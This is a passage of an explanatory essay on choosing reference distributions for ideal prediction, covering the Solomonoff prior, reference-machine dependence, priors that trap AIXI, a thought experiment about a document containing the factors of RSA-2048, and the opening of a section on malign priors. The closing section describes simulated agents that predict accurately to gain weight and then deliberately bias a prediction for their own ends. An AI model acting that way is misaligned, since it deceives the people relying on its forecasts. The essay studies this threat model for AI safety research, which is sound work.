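# Choosing a reference distribution for ideal prediction: Solomonoff, physical and human priors, malign hypotheses and self-reference

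## Why data alone do not define the best prediction

A predictor is a rule that turns the observations so far into probabilities for what comes next. People usually judge a predictor, such as a weather model or a language model, by comparing its forecasts with the outcomes. This works only for outcomes that somebody eventually sees. Calling one prediction better than another in any other case requires a different standard. A reference distribution is a probability distribution that defines the right prediction in cases the data do not cover. The main candidates give different answers because they come from different sources, namely the theory of computation, physics and the way humans generalise.

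The choice of reference distribution matters for AI safety, where some researchers want to know whether a perfect predictor would be safe to use. In *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*, Finnveden (2021) disputed an argument that it would be unsafe, and much of the disagreement was about what "perfect" means. He notes that defining optimal performance requires both a loss function and a distribution of cases on which to evaluate the predictor.

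### Scoring a forecast

The simplest setting is sequential prediction, as described in *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026). Symbols arrive one at a time, each either 0 or 1. Before each symbol arrives, the predictor uses the whole string so far to assign a probability to 0 and to 1. Two symbols are enough because computers already store text, images and sound as strings of bits.

A loss function scores each forecast once the outcome is known. The standard one here is the logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the actual outcome. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is measured in bits. If the predictor gave the symbol that arrives a probability of 1/2, the loss is 1 bit. A probability of 1/8 gives a loss of 3 bits, a probability of 1 gives zero loss, and a probability of 0 gives infinite loss. The losses over a string add up to minus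 the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the entire string. For example, a predictor that always gives one half assigns probability 1/256 to each string of eight symbols, so its total loss on any such string is 8 bits.

The best forecast can change with the loss function. Suppose the chance of rain is 70 per cent every day. A forecaster who earns a point for naming the right outcome should say "rain" each morning. Under logarithmic loss, forecasting rain with certainty would give her an infinite loss on the first dry day. Her best forecast is then 70 per cent, with an average loss of about 0.88 bits a day. If she forecasts 90 per cent instead, the average rises to 1.10 bits. For any set of outcomes, the forecast with the lowest average logarithmic loss is the distribution of the cases itself. So once people agree on logarithmic loss, a disagreement about the best predictor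 is a disagreement about the distribution of cases.

### Where the data stop deciding

Nobody starts out knowing the distribution, so a Bayesian lists hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability to every string, and gives each one a starting weight, its prior probability. Suppose there are two hypotheses about a source of bits, a fair coin and a device that alternates 0 and 1, starting with 0, and each has a prior of 1/2. If the source produces 01010101, that string has probability 1/256 under the coin hypothesis and 1 under the alternation hypothesis. Multiplying the priors by these numbers and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives posterior probabilities of 1/257 for the coin and 256/257 for alternation. A mixture predictor averages the forecasts of all the hypotheses, weighted by their current probabilities. In this example, it gives a probability of about 0.998 that the next symbol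 is 0.

The mixture lost only 0.994 bits over the eight symbols, while the alternation hypothesis lost none. A predictor's regret relative to another is its extra total loss on the same sequence. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that, on any string, a mixture's regret relative to a hypothesis with starting weight *w* is at most −log *w*, which is 1 bit here.

Another possible hypothesis is a device that alternates for eight symbols and then prints 1 forever. Like plain alternation, it gives 01010101 a probability of 1, so after eight symbols the ratio between the two hypotheses' weights is still the one somebody chose before seeing any data. If we ignore the coin, a person who began at three to one for plain alternation now gives 0 a probability of 3/4 as the next symbol, while a person who began at one to three gives it 1/4, although both have reasoned correctly from the same data. A ninth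 symbol would decide between these two hypotheses, but other devices alternate for nine symbols, or a million, before they change, and every finite record of alternation is consistent with infinitely many of them.

The regret bound does not help here because it limits only the total regret over the whole run, so the loss can fall on any forecast. A 50-bit bound allows a single forecast to give the true outcome a probability of 2^-50, even if that is the only forecast anyone cares about.

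Most Bayesians accept that data alone do not define the best prediction. On what Sterkenburg describes as the establishment view, rationality requires coherent probabilities and correct updating, and the prior only expresses assumptions that have no absolute justification. Similarly, the "no free lunch" results in machine learning show that every learning algorithm needs biases, and that biases that help in some circumstances do harm in others.

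### Programs as hypotheses

One attempt to do better is to list every hypothesis that a computer could run. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, a finite table of rules for moving along an endless tape and reading or writing one symbol at a time. Two rules are enough for alternation: in state A, write 0, step right and go to state B; in state B, write 1, step right and go to state A. A universal Turing machine can run any other Turing machine from a coded description, called a program. Any program that prints bits is thus a hypothesis about where a string came from and how it continues. For example, the program "print 01 for ever" represents the alternating device. Programs can also print probabilities, so a program that gives each symbol a probability of one half represents the coin.

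Programs can be compared by length. The description length of a string, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen universal machine, called the reference machine. On most machines anyone would think to choose, a string of a million alternating symbols has a very small description length. A record of a million coin tosses nearly always needs about a million bits, because short programs are scarce. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. Running time does not count, so a two-line program that would take longer than the age of the universe to finish is still a short program.

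A universal prior gives some weight to every hypothesis in a very broad computable class like this one, so that enough data can overcome any wrong starting weights. But there are many universal priors, and, as Finnveden points out, they lead to different predictions, so ideal reasoning from an arbitrary one does not amount to perfect prediction. For example, some universal priors give more weight to the program "alternate for a million symbols, then print 1" than to plain alternation.

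### Four ways to fix the right answer

Many tasks avoid all or most of this problem. Finnveden sorts prediction tasks by where the correct answer comes from, and in three of his four cases something other than a prior can determine that answer.

In chess, a few lines of code can check whether a program has won, so optimal performance is unambiguous. Other tasks can only be checked against later events, as when an AI system predicts each bit that a camera will record. One could require the system to predict the actual outcome every time, or only to give the best probabilities under some stated uncertainty. Finnveden doubts that this difference matters much. He worries more that people may act on the forecast and so change what the camera records.

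Human labellers supplied the answers for the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection for training image classifiers, but they don't label the new photographs given to a finished classifier. We can still define the right answer for a new photograph as the label that the labeller would have given. Because labellers are not perfectly consistent, this answer has to be a set of probabilities. It also rests on a counterfactual, though a fairly modest one in which only the photograph changes.

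Text has no labeller to hold fixed in this way. Finnveden imagines giving the opening "Hi I'm Lukas and…" to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained on text from the internet. To continue it, the model mostly has to infer what kind of source produced it, apparently someone called Lukas who is introducing himself in a world where people have reason to do that. Treating the opening like a photograph would instead mean asking how a random person would carry on after discovering that they had just typed those words, which is a very strange question. Finnveden expresses the contrast in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For labelled data, the target is *p*(*y* | do(*x*)), the probability of answer *y* when someone sets the input to *x* and changes nothing else. For text, it is *p*(*y* | *x*), the probability of continuation *y* given that *x* occurred without such an intervention.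 The second quantity equals *p*(*x*, *y*) divided by *p*(*x*), so it requires a distribution over openings and continuations together.

Any collection of text is tiny compared with the number of openings a user could type, and for nearly all of those openings no continuation exists anywhere. To define the right continuation, a person has to posit an imaginary process that keeps producing text of the same kind far beyond what exists. The probabilities of that process are the reference distribution. The collected text fits a great many such processes equally well, so a person has to choose among them.

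### A document that opens with the factors of RSA-2048

The candidate distributions may well agree closely enough after an ordinary opening that nobody would notice which one was chosen, but they differ noticeably after a stranger one. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two primes, one of a series of challenge numbers for gauging the security of RSA encryption. Cook explains in *New RSA number factored* that this security depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. A computer can multiply two primes almost instantly, but there is no publicly known way to recover them from a product of this size in a reasonable time.

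On 1 December 2026 the anonymous monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* listed RSA-2048 as unfactored. The factoring record was 896 bits. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two prime factors of that number, which Weis found with Anthropic's model Claude on 19 September. The site estimates that factoring RSA-896 would take a single graphics processor about 30 years and, by extrapolation, that RSA-2048 would take about 35 billion times as much work.

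In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies are withholding their methods. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reports that neither they nor the US government have named the affected standards, and the talk of a broken RSA is speculation. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, reads the National Security Agency's warning of 2 December as pointing to 256-bit elliptic curves, a different family of methods, and thinks that RSA might do as a stopgap. Nobody had published factors of RSA-2048 by 6 December. The example can stay, except that "nobody knows the factors" has to become "nobody has published them".

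Suppose a predictor trained on existing text receives a document whose first line is two primes with the product RSA-2048. One multiplication is enough to check this. Who wrote the document, and what does the next line contain?

Luck can be ruled out, since the odds of guessing the primes are worse than one in 2 to the power of 1,000. Whoever set the challenge must once have had the primes and could have kept a copy. A laboratory or an intelligence service may have found a factoring method and kept it secret. Or the writer may live in a later decade and own a large quantum computer. Londe (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, estimates that about 23,000 cat qubits, a superconducting type designed to suppress one of the two basic kinds of error, could factor the number in 3.14 days. *Is RSA broken?* gives 21 as the largest number that quantum hardware has factored with Shor's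 algorithm. The document might also be the output of a short program, with no human history behind it. Such a program can find the primes by trying one divisor after another, and description length does not take its running time into account. These possible authors would write different second lines. One might begin a ransom demand, and another a historical account of how the number was factored.

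All of the explanations are very improbable beforehand, but their relative weights still matter, because the probability of a continuation is a ratio and the small probability of the opening cancels out. If a reference distribution gives a weight of 2 to the power of minus 60 to the leak and 2 to the power of minus 50 to a much odder source, and both would produce this opening, the odder one gets more than 99.9 per cent of the posterior between the two. Training data cannot correct these weights directly, since the data contain no document of this kind. The factorised number comes from Finnveden, who remarks in passing that a question with its correct factorisation might shift the most likely source to "some very strange subset of worlds", but is unsure whether this would be a problem.

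There are three families of reference distribution. The Solomonoff prior is a universal prior that gives shorter programs more weight, and under it the right continuation is whatever the programs that fit the data would print next. A measure drawn from physics starts at a moment in Earth's past, follows all the futures that quantum mechanics allows, weighted by their probabilities, and keeps the ones in which the same training data came about. A definition based on human judgement says the right continuation is the one people would expect if they became really good at predicting the text.

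Two problems complicate the choice of a reference distribution. The distribution may give too much weight to malign hypotheses, which contain agents who predict well until a chosen moment and then bias a prediction for their own ends. The predictor is also part of the world it predicts, so its output can change the outcome, as when a published forecast of a bank run starts one.

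## Writing down the Solomonoff prior and choosing its reference machine

Ray Solomonoff proposed his prior in 1964, and Leonid Levin gave it a rigorous form around 1970. Solomonoff's version feeds random input to a computer, while Levin's averages over a list of hypotheses. Neither version specifies the reference machine, and much of the dispute over the prior is about how much that choice matters.

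### Random input to a universal machine

The definition uses a monotone Turing machine, which reads its input tape and writes its output tape in one direction only, and has a third tape for working. It cannot erase its output, so further input can only lengthen the output. The reference machine *U* is a universal machine of this kind. Each of its programs starts with a code word that picks one machine from a list of all monotone machines, and the rest of the program is that machine's input. No code word is the beginning of another, so the end of the code word is always unambiguous.

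Now toss a fair coin for every bit of the input. The Solomonoff prior of a string *x*, written *M*(*x*), is the probability that the output of *U* begins with *x*. Any particular program of *n* bits comes up with probability 2^-*n*, so

*M*(*x*) = the sum of 2^-length(*p*) over all minimal programs *p* for *x*.

A program is minimal for *x* if *U* has to read all of it before it has printed *x*. Suppose 0101 had only two minimal programs, 110 and 01111. Then *M*(0101) would be 1/8 + 1/32, or 5/32. In fact, every string has infinitely many minimal programs on a universal machine, and most of them add very little to the sum. After *x*, the predicted probability that the next symbol is 1 is *M*(*x*1)/*M*(*x*).

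*M* is a semimeasure, a function that behaves like a probability distribution except that *M*(*x*0) and *M*(*x*1) can add up to less than *M*(*x*). *M* has such shortfalls because some inputs make *U* print a few symbols and then run forever without printing another. The shortfall after *x* is the probability that *U* prints *x* and then nothing more.

No algorithm can compute *M*(*x*), because no algorithm can always tell whether a running program will print anything more. But an algorithm can approximate *M*(*x*) from below by running all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and adding 2^-length(*p*) to a total whenever a minimal program *p* prints *x*. The total never falls and converges to *M*(*x*), although nobody can tell how far it still has to rise. A function that an algorithm can approximate this way is called lower semicomputable, or semicomputable for short.

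### The same prior as a mixture

Levin's version starts from a list ν₁, ν₂, ν₃ and so on of all semicomputable semimeasures. The fair coin and the alternating device are on the list, and so is every probability model that a computer can evaluate. Each entry gets a positive weight. The weights add up to at most 1 and must themselves be semicomputable. The universal mixture is

ξ(*x*) = *w*₁ν₁(*x*) + *w*₂ν₂(*x*) + *w*₃ν₃(*x*) + …

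A mixture of only the computable probability distributions would have no shortfalls. But no algorithm can list exactly those distributions, and their mixture is not itself computable, because no computable predictor is universal. The wider class does contain its own mixtures, but Sterkenburg is not sure that this is worth the trouble. He points out that anyone who has already accepted an incomputable predictor could mix only the computable distributions and get probabilities that have no shortfalls and converge to the truth on every computable source.

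Mathematicians had long known that the two versions agree up to a constant factor. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) proved in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* that both versions define the same set of priors, if one ignores the empty string. To show that every *M* is a universal mixture, they use the fact that each program for *U* splits in exactly one way into a code word for some machine and an input for that machine. The sum that defines *M* therefore splits into one part per machine, and each part is a semicomputable semimeasure multiplied by 2 to the power of minus the length of the code word. These powers of 2 are the weights of the mixture. To show that every universal mixture is also an *M* for some machine, they break each weight into powers of one half and build a machine with one code word for each piece. A weight of 3/8, for example, becomes 1/4 + 1/8 and gets code words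 of 2 and 3 bits.

The theorem implies that choosing a reference machine is equivalent to choosing starting weights. If someone wants a favourite hypothesis to start with a weight of one half, they can choose a universal machine whose Solomonoff prior gives it that weight.

Wood and colleagues also found that a prior can have domination, the property that makes these mixtures useful, without being one of them. One distribution dominates another if it never gives a string less than a fixed fraction of the other's probability. Any semimeasure that dominates the whole class still does so after being altered to make the first symbol 0 or 1 with probability exactly one half each. No universal machine generates the altered semimeasure, because its first-symbol probabilities sum to one, while every universal machine has some programs that print nothing, which brings the sum below one. Wood and colleagues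 left open whether Solomonoff priors have any advantage over dominating priors that no universal machine generates.

### What the weight of the true source guarantees

Let μ be the semimeasure that describes the real source, and let *w* be its weight in the mixture. For any string *x*:

ξ(*x*) ≥ *w* μ(*x*)

−log ξ(*x*) ≤ −log μ(*x*) − log *w*

loss of ξ on *x* − loss of μ on *x* ≤ −log *w*

The first line holds because ξ(*x*) is a sum of nonnegative terms, one of which is *w* μ(*x*). Taking logarithms and changing the signs gives the second line. The third follows because total logarithmic loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole string. The argument doesn't assume that μ is true, so the bound on regret holds against every hypothesis on the list and on every string.

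Suppose the shortest description of the source takes 100 bits on the reference machine. Its weight is then at least 2^-100, and the predictor loses at most 100 bits more than someone who knew the source from the start. Over a million symbols, that averages at most 0.0001 bits per symbol. Nobody needs to know which source it is, or even to have thought of it.

The guarantee can be empty for a complex source. A patternless string of a million symbols has a description length of about a million bits, so the bound allows an excess of one bit per symbol, and forecasting one half every time does equally well. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, give an example in which the total bound is true but misleading. A source repeatedly shows the same picture, which has a description length of about a million bits. The total bound permits about a million bits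 of loss, but nearly all of it falls on the first showing. They give a second bound for errors still to come, which depends on the description length of the source *given the data so far*, plus the description length of the number of symbols seen. After one showing, the source has a short description because it only has to copy the picture again. But the second bound is hardly better than the first if the source is about to do something that its history gives no hint of.

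Neither bound guarantees that a particular forecast is accurate, since the whole loss may still fall on a single symbol. Rathmanner and Hutter calculate that after *n* ones in a row, the prior probability of a 0 is 2 to the power of minus the description length of *n*, up to a constant factor. Simple numbers have short descriptions, so the forecast is least steady after a simple number of ones. For example, the predictor gives a 0 a higher probability after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093. They find this less absurd than it looks, since changes in the real world do seem to favour simple numbers, and the probability of a 0 is tiny in both cases.

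### From one sequence to a training set

Language models learn from millions of separate documents, but the bound above applies to a single string. Joining the documents into one string makes their order part of the data. If the documents were sorted alphabetically, the predictor would learn the sorting as well as the language. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) adds a level to the prior to avoid this.

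The new level is a hyperprior *H*, which spreads weight over reference machines. The probability of a document is the average of the probabilities that the machines' Solomonoff priors give it, weighted by *H*. For each training document, the predictor multiplies each machine's weight by the probability that the machine's prior gave the document. If two machines start with equal weight and the first gives every document twice the probability that the second does, the first has 1,024 times the weight of the second after ten documents. The order of the documents doesn't affect the final weights, because multiplication is commutative. The predictor then uses the updated weights to predict new documents, much as a trained language model applies what it learned in training to a new prompt.

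The same three-line argument proves the regret bound here. If the machine that generates the data has weight *H*(*U*μ), the total excess loss on the training set is below −log *H*(*U*μ), however many documents there are. With a weight of 2^-100 and 10,000 documents, the average excess loss is below 0.01 bits per document. Young also shows that the expected excess loss on a new document from the same generator tends to zero as the training set grows.

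The extra level produces no new priors. Young's equivalence theorem states that if a list of semicomputable semimeasures includes every universal mixture, and each entry gets a positive weight, the resulting mixture is also universal. So the hierarchical priors over single sequences are exactly the Solomonoff priors. This set is the same whether the hyperprior covers only universal machines or all machines, which is convenient because no algorithm can decide in general which machines are universal. Training amounts to changing the reference machine to suit the data.

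Young calls the scheme the ideal unbounded solution to machine learning over sets of sequences. Part of his case is Bruno de Finetti's theorem that any distribution that ignores the order of its observations is a mixture of distributions that generate each observation independently. He assumes without proof that the mixture stays semicomputable when the observations are documents. A more serious limit for defining right answers in unseen cases is that the predictor converges only on average over documents, weighted by how likely the generator is to produce them. If a document has probability 2^-60, the predictor can be completely wrong about what follows the document's first line and the average will hardly change. The scheme also leaves open which hyperprior to use.

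### What another machine costs

Let *V* be a second universal machine. *U* can run any program written for *V* if the program is preceded by an interpreter, a fixed block of code that translates *V*'s language into *U*'s. If the interpreter is *c* bits long, the shortest description of any string on *U* is at most *c* bits longer than on *V*. Since there is also an interpreter in the other direction, the two lengths differ by at most a constant, which is the same for every string. This is the invariance theorem, and defenders of the prior often cite it to argue that the choice of machine is harmless.

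Suppose that both interpreters take 20 bits and that two hypotheses fit all the data so far but disagree about the next symbol. Hypothesis A takes 50 bits on either machine. Hypothesis B takes 60 bits on *U* but only 40 on *V*, because *V*'s designer happened to make one of B's operations a basic instruction. This 20-bit difference makes B's weight 2^20, or 1,048,576, times as large on *V* as on *U*. A therefore outweighs B by a factor of 1,024 on *U*, and B outweighs A by the same factor on *V*. If we ignore all other hypotheses, the two predictors make opposite forecasts, and each gives its own forecast a probability of 99.9 per cent.

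The invariance theorem holds throughout this example. The total losses of the two predictors never differ by more than 20 bits on any string, or 0.00002 bits per symbol over a million symbols. The choice of machine therefore matters little when the aim is a low average loss over a long run. It can still matter when the aim is to find the right forecast at one point, because a factor of a million can change that forecast completely. Interpreters between ordinary programming languages are also far longer than 20 bits, so the theorem allows much larger differences between predictors based on those languages.

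The constant depends on which two machines are compared. Sterkenburg stresses that, for a given string, one can choose two machines so that the values they assign it differ by as much as one likes. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, connects this to Nelson Goodman's "grue" puzzle. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, but the next one cannot be both. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. On a machine with suitably strange basic instructions, the second program is shorter, so that machine's Solomonoff prior favours the grue-like continuation.

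### Priors that trap an agent

A predictor with a bad reference machine gets corrected because it sees the outcome whatever it forecast, but an agent may not get corrected, because it sees only the results of its own actions. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs two priors that make AIXI fail. AIXI is Hutter's idealised agent, which takes the actions with the highest expected reward under a universal mixture.

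With the indifference prior, the agent expects the same reward whatever it does. The agent cares about a fixed number of steps, *m*, and chooses 0 or 1 at each. The reference machine reads *m* random bits at the start of its program and uses each one to decide whether to flip the corresponding action before passing it to the environment, so the environment receives pure noise. This machine is visibly odd, because it has no program of *m* bits or fewer.

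The dogmatic prior is more troubling. Pick any computable policy, even "do nothing". Let ξ be an ordinary universal mixture, and let ν be an environment that behaves exactly as ξ expects while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward for ever after the first departure from it. The new prior is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

where ε is a small number. While the agent obeys, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything that it sees, so no observation can shift weight between them. Let ε be 0.01 and rewards run from 0 to 1. The agent is then 99 per cent sure of ν for as long as it obeys. It expects less than 0.01 from disobeying, so it obeys whenever the policy promises more than 0.01. The evidence that would free it lies behind an action that it never takes.

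Leike and Hutter apply this to a prediction task with a reward of 1 for each correct bit. A policy that gets only every third bit right earns a third of the maximum, less than random guessing would earn, yet a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow it. This happens only if AIXI cares about later rewards. If it looks only one step ahead, it ignores the threat and predicts well. The usual remedy for long-sighted agents is deliberate exploration, but this requires actions that the agent itself expects to be very harmful or dangerous. So AIXI has no invariance theorem, and they conclude that it is a theory of intelligence relative to a machine.

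When a predictor only observes, the bad priors mainly show that calling a prior "universal" rules out little. They matter more if people act on the forecasts, because those actions determine which outcomes anyone sees.

### Looking for a natural machine

One response is to rule out strange machines. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest calling a machine natural if it makes no arbitrary, intuitively complex string look simple. Nobody designs a processor with a long random number built into its instructions, so a program that uses such a number must contain it in full when written in ordinary machine code. As a formal test, they consider requiring that a natural machine have a short interpreter on a universally accepted reference machine. They acknowledge that there is no such agreed machine, and that choosing the most natural one as the reference would be circular.

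The test is also weaker than it looks, because a machine can have short interpreters in both directions and still trap the agent. Leike and Hutter calculated interpreter sizes for both the indifference prior and the dogmatic prior. The indifference prior fails the test when the agent's lifetime is long, since an interpreter for an ordinary machine then needs *m* bits. But with the dogmatic prior, running the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one takes fewer than ten extra bits when ε is 0.01. The interpreter in the other direction is roughly as long as the description of the ordinary machine, the policy and ε, and "do nothing" is a very short policy.

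In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a reference machine by giving more weight to universal computers that others emulate easily. A universal computer fed random bits will sooner or later start to emulate another, which may go on to emulate a third, so random input produces a random walk through all the universal computers. If the walk settled down to visiting each computer a fixed share of the time, those shares would be a natural set of weights that did not depend on where the walk began. Müller proved that no such shares exist because the walk is transient, meaning that it returns to any given computer only finitely often. He argues that any attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will leave some ambiguity of this kind.

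Rathmanner and Hutter propose keeping the reference machine and reducing its influence by giving the predictor background knowledge, since nobody predicts without any. One can measure the description length of each hypothesis given the knowledge as extra input, which suits a theory that people already believe. Or one can put the knowledge before the data, as if the predictor had observed it first, which suits records of earlier experiments. In the extreme case, the knowledge is all of science, and they argue that the combined string of knowledge and data is then so long that the reference machine will hardly affect the forecast.

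This works when the background knowledge bears on the question. A physics library contains many billions of bits, and if the hypotheses disagree about anything in it, the evidence quickly overcomes a handicap of 20 bits, or even 20,000. But if two hypotheses fit the whole library equally well and differ only in what they predict afterwards, their relative odds still depend entirely on the choice of machine. And because the library is finite, for any continuation of it there is some universal machine that makes that continuation the most probable.

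### Convergence or computability

The two standard complaints about the Solomonoff prior are that it depends on the choice of machine and that nobody can compute it. Defenders usually answer the first by saying that different Solomonoff priors converge. Each prior dominates all the others, so a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 applies (strictly, after rescaling the priors so that their probabilities sum to 1). It follows that, under either of two such priors, their largest disagreement about any event will shrink to zero with probability 1 as the data accumulate. Sterkenburg notes that every pair of these predictors still has exceptional sequences on which their forecasts never converge. Defenders usually answer the second complaint by saying that people can approximate the prior, for example by cutting off the search for programs after a fixed time.

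Neth argues that nobody can give both answers at once. Any usable approximation is a computable probability distribution, and every such distribution gives probability zero to some computable sequence. If two approximations give probability zero to different sequences, neither has to dominate the other, and the convergence theorem no longer applies. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved in 2018 that in such a case at least one of the two must give positive probability to polarisation, in which the same evidence drives them towards complete disagreement. One could admit only approximations that give probability zero to the same sequences, but then everybody would have ruled out certain computable patterns before seeing any data, which the prior was supposed to avoid.

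A referee objected to Neth that the approximations are only tools for reporting probabilities, and that the person's real prior is the incomputable one. Neth replies that a physical agent probably cannot have an incomputable prior, since it can represent and act on only what it can compute. This is plausible for an agent, but a reference distribution only has to define the right answer, and nobody has to hold it as a belief. A quantity can be well defined even if no algorithm computes it, so anyone who wants only a definition can accept incomputability and keep the convergence theorem.

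Convergence helps such a person very little, because they wanted a reference distribution for when the data run out, and the theorem does not say how soon two priors will agree. In the discussion under Finnveden's *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*, one commenter suggests defining optimal performance by the limit of infinite data, where the reference machine stops mattering. That would fix the answers, but it does not solve the problem of choosing a prior when data are limited.

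Incomputability also undermines the idea that the prior is a gold standard for practical methods to approach. The forecasts are harder to approximate than *M* because they are ratios, and a longer computation can temporarily make the estimate worse. Sterkenburg adds that for any computable prediction method, someone can design a universal machine and a cut-off that make the method count as an approximation to the Solomonoff prior. Advice to approximate the prior therefore gives no guidance until someone specifies the machine.

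### Whether simplicity does any work

Many authors take the prior as a justification of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations. They reason that short programs get more weight and the resulting predictor provably learns every computable source, so simplicity seems to explain its success. Sterkenburg objects that the proof never uses simplicity. The three lines above use only domination, which holds whenever the true source has positive weight. A mixture that gave the longer of its first billion hypotheses more weight would still converge.

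His second argument uses a theorem that generalises the one by Wood and colleagues to input from a biased coin. If the coin lands on 0 nine times out of ten, a program's probability depends on how many zeros it contains as well as on its length, so a long program can easily be more probable than a short one. Yet as the reference machine varies, the biased coin yields exactly the same set of priors as a fair one. The link between probability and length is therefore a feature of one way of writing these priors down, and other ways lack it.

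The best reply is that some weights give better bounds than others. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* mentions an argument, credited to discussions with Cole Wyeth, that the Solomonoff prior has the optimal bound among all semicomputable priors. Up to a constant factor, the weight 2^-(description length) is at least as large as the weight that any other semicomputable prior gives to the same hypothesis. Switching to another such prior, even one tailored to a particular kind of source, can therefore improve the bound for any source by at most a fixed number of bits. There is also a limit on how far any prior can favour complexity, because its weights must add up to 1. At most 1,024 hypotheses can have a weight of 2^-10 or more, for example, so a prior on an infinite list has to give very little weight to nearly all of the hypotheses with long descriptions.

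The same essay derives the preference for simplicity from a weaker-looking premise, that some computer generates our world from a program we know nothing about. If ignorance means treating each bit of the program as a fair coin toss, worlds with short programs are more probable, without a separate assumption of Occam's razor. The biased coin shows that this argument depends on a choice of programming language, because a fair coin is the natural way to represent ignorance about a program only after someone has chosen the program's language.

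Rathmanner and Hutter appeal to observation instead. Image compressors that look for simple repeating structure work very well on pictures of natural scenery, and numbers with short descriptions appear on the internet more often than others of similar size. This is good evidence that our world is simple by the standards of ordinary computers. But extending it to unobserved cases requires induction, so it gives people who already trust induction a reason to choose an ordinary machine without showing why induction works.

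Favoring simpler hypotheses is partly justified because it gives nearly the best guarantee for every source at once. But this guarantee fixes the weights only up to a constant factor, which depends on the reference machine. The choice of machine has little practical effect where data are plentiful, but the constant may determine the forecast in cases the data don't cover.

### The document with the factors of RSA-2048

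Suppose a predictor with a Solomonoff prior has learned from all existing text and now reads a document that opens with the two correct primes. All serious hypotheses share a long stretch of program that accounts for the existing text. This shared part cancels when we compare them, so their relative weights depend only on the additional bits each one needs to explain the opening.

A hypothesis that stores one of the primes needs about 1,000 additional bits, because each prime has roughly 1,024 bits and the other follows by division. A second hypothesis keeps simulating our world until somebody there leaks the factors. It needs additional bits because a leak is improbable, and in the earlier illustration that took 60 bits. A third produces text in the usual way, but at one document it looks up RSA-2048 in the training data and factors it by the slow search described earlier. This prior doesn't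 penalize running time, so the program needs only a few instructions for the search and a few more to mark the place.

If the factors were leaked, a person writes the second line, but if the program just calculated them, the second line is whatever the rest of the program prints, perhaps the factors of another number in the challenge list. Suppose the exception for this calculation takes 70 bits to specify on universal machine *U*. The leak is then about 1,000 times as probable, so the second line is probably a human explanation. On machine *V*, which is also universal but has factoring as a basic instruction, the exception takes 50 bits and is about 1,000 times as probable as the leak, so the second line is probably more program output.

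More ordinary text would not reveal which machine to use. A machine that reserves 2^-50 of its probability for this oddity gives every ordinary document slightly less than it otherwise could, so Young's hyperprior does lower the machine's weight, by a factor of 1 − 2^-50 per document. After a trillion documents, the machine would have lost about a thousandth of its weight.

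## Estimating how much weight malign hypotheses receive

The programs that factored RSA-2048 had no aims, but other programs in the Solomonoff prior simulate whole universes, some of which may contain agents that do. If those agents predict well for a while and then deliberately give wrong predictions, the program is a malign hypothesis. Every universal prior gives such hypotheses some weight. Their influence depends on how that weight compares with the weight of the intended hypothesis, which describes the real source of the data and keeps predicting the data correctly.

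The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, that agents of this kind are probably the largest part of the prior whenever somebody uses it for an important decision. The LessWrong page *Malign Prior Arguments* lists ten later posts on the subject, from 2018 to 2025. Nobody can compute the weights exactly, so the debate is mostly about rough guesses at description lengths.

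### How simulated agents could gain weight

Christiano starts by noting that a short program can describe a universe. Conway's Game of Life, for example, is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, with one short rule that sets each cell's next state from its current state and its number of living neighbours. Patterns in it can grow, move and carry out any computation. Christiano expects that Turing machines with only two to four states can run universes in which life could exist. The program needs to contain only the laws and the starting state, so the inhabitants add nothing to its length. If some of them evolve to have preferences, they will tend to spread, and late in the universe's history they may control most of what happens there.

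To count as a hypothesis about data, the program must also print something, so it needs a rule for reading bits out of its universe, such as "report the state of this cell every thousand steps". The inhabitants cannot see the rule. But if they complete their physics and discover that a very short program generates their universe, they can infer that it has a noticeable weight in some universal priors, and that the predictions of anyone who uses one of those priors depend partly on what the inhabitants do.

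Some inhabitants may want to exploit this. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, gives the example of a civilisation that uses the prior to decide which program to write and run next. Agents who could sway that decision might get the civilisation to write programs that serve the agents' values, or even recreate the agents in the civilisation's universe.

The agents then simulate many other universes, look for civilisations that base important decisions on a universal prior, and record the data that each civilisation gave its predictor. They pick one of these sequences at random, favouring those that inform the decisions they care about most, and write it wherever in their universe a short program would be likely to read. As long as the sequence matches the real data, their hypothesis gains weight relative to worse predictors. They then write different data at the point where they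 want to influence a prediction.

Christiano expects these agents to predict well because the best forecast under logarithmic loss is the distribution of the cases itself. Let *q* be the distribution of all the sequences that anyone anywhere feeds into a universal prior before an important decision. Agents who sample from *q* are using the best possible forecast for those cases, so on average their share of the weight can only grow as data arrive, until they choose to use it. Christiano guessed that their starting weight, among programs that do anything interesting, is more than one in a million or one in a billion, a penalty of about 20 or 30 bits. But this average is over all the predictors the agents might target, so they could still do badly against any particular one.

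### Why the shortest program may take a detour

A description of a second universe could be shorter than a direct description of the data, odd as that seems. Xu explains how with an invented programming language called python^10. It is like Python, except that a programmer must type every letter of a command ten times, but types text inside quotation marks normally.

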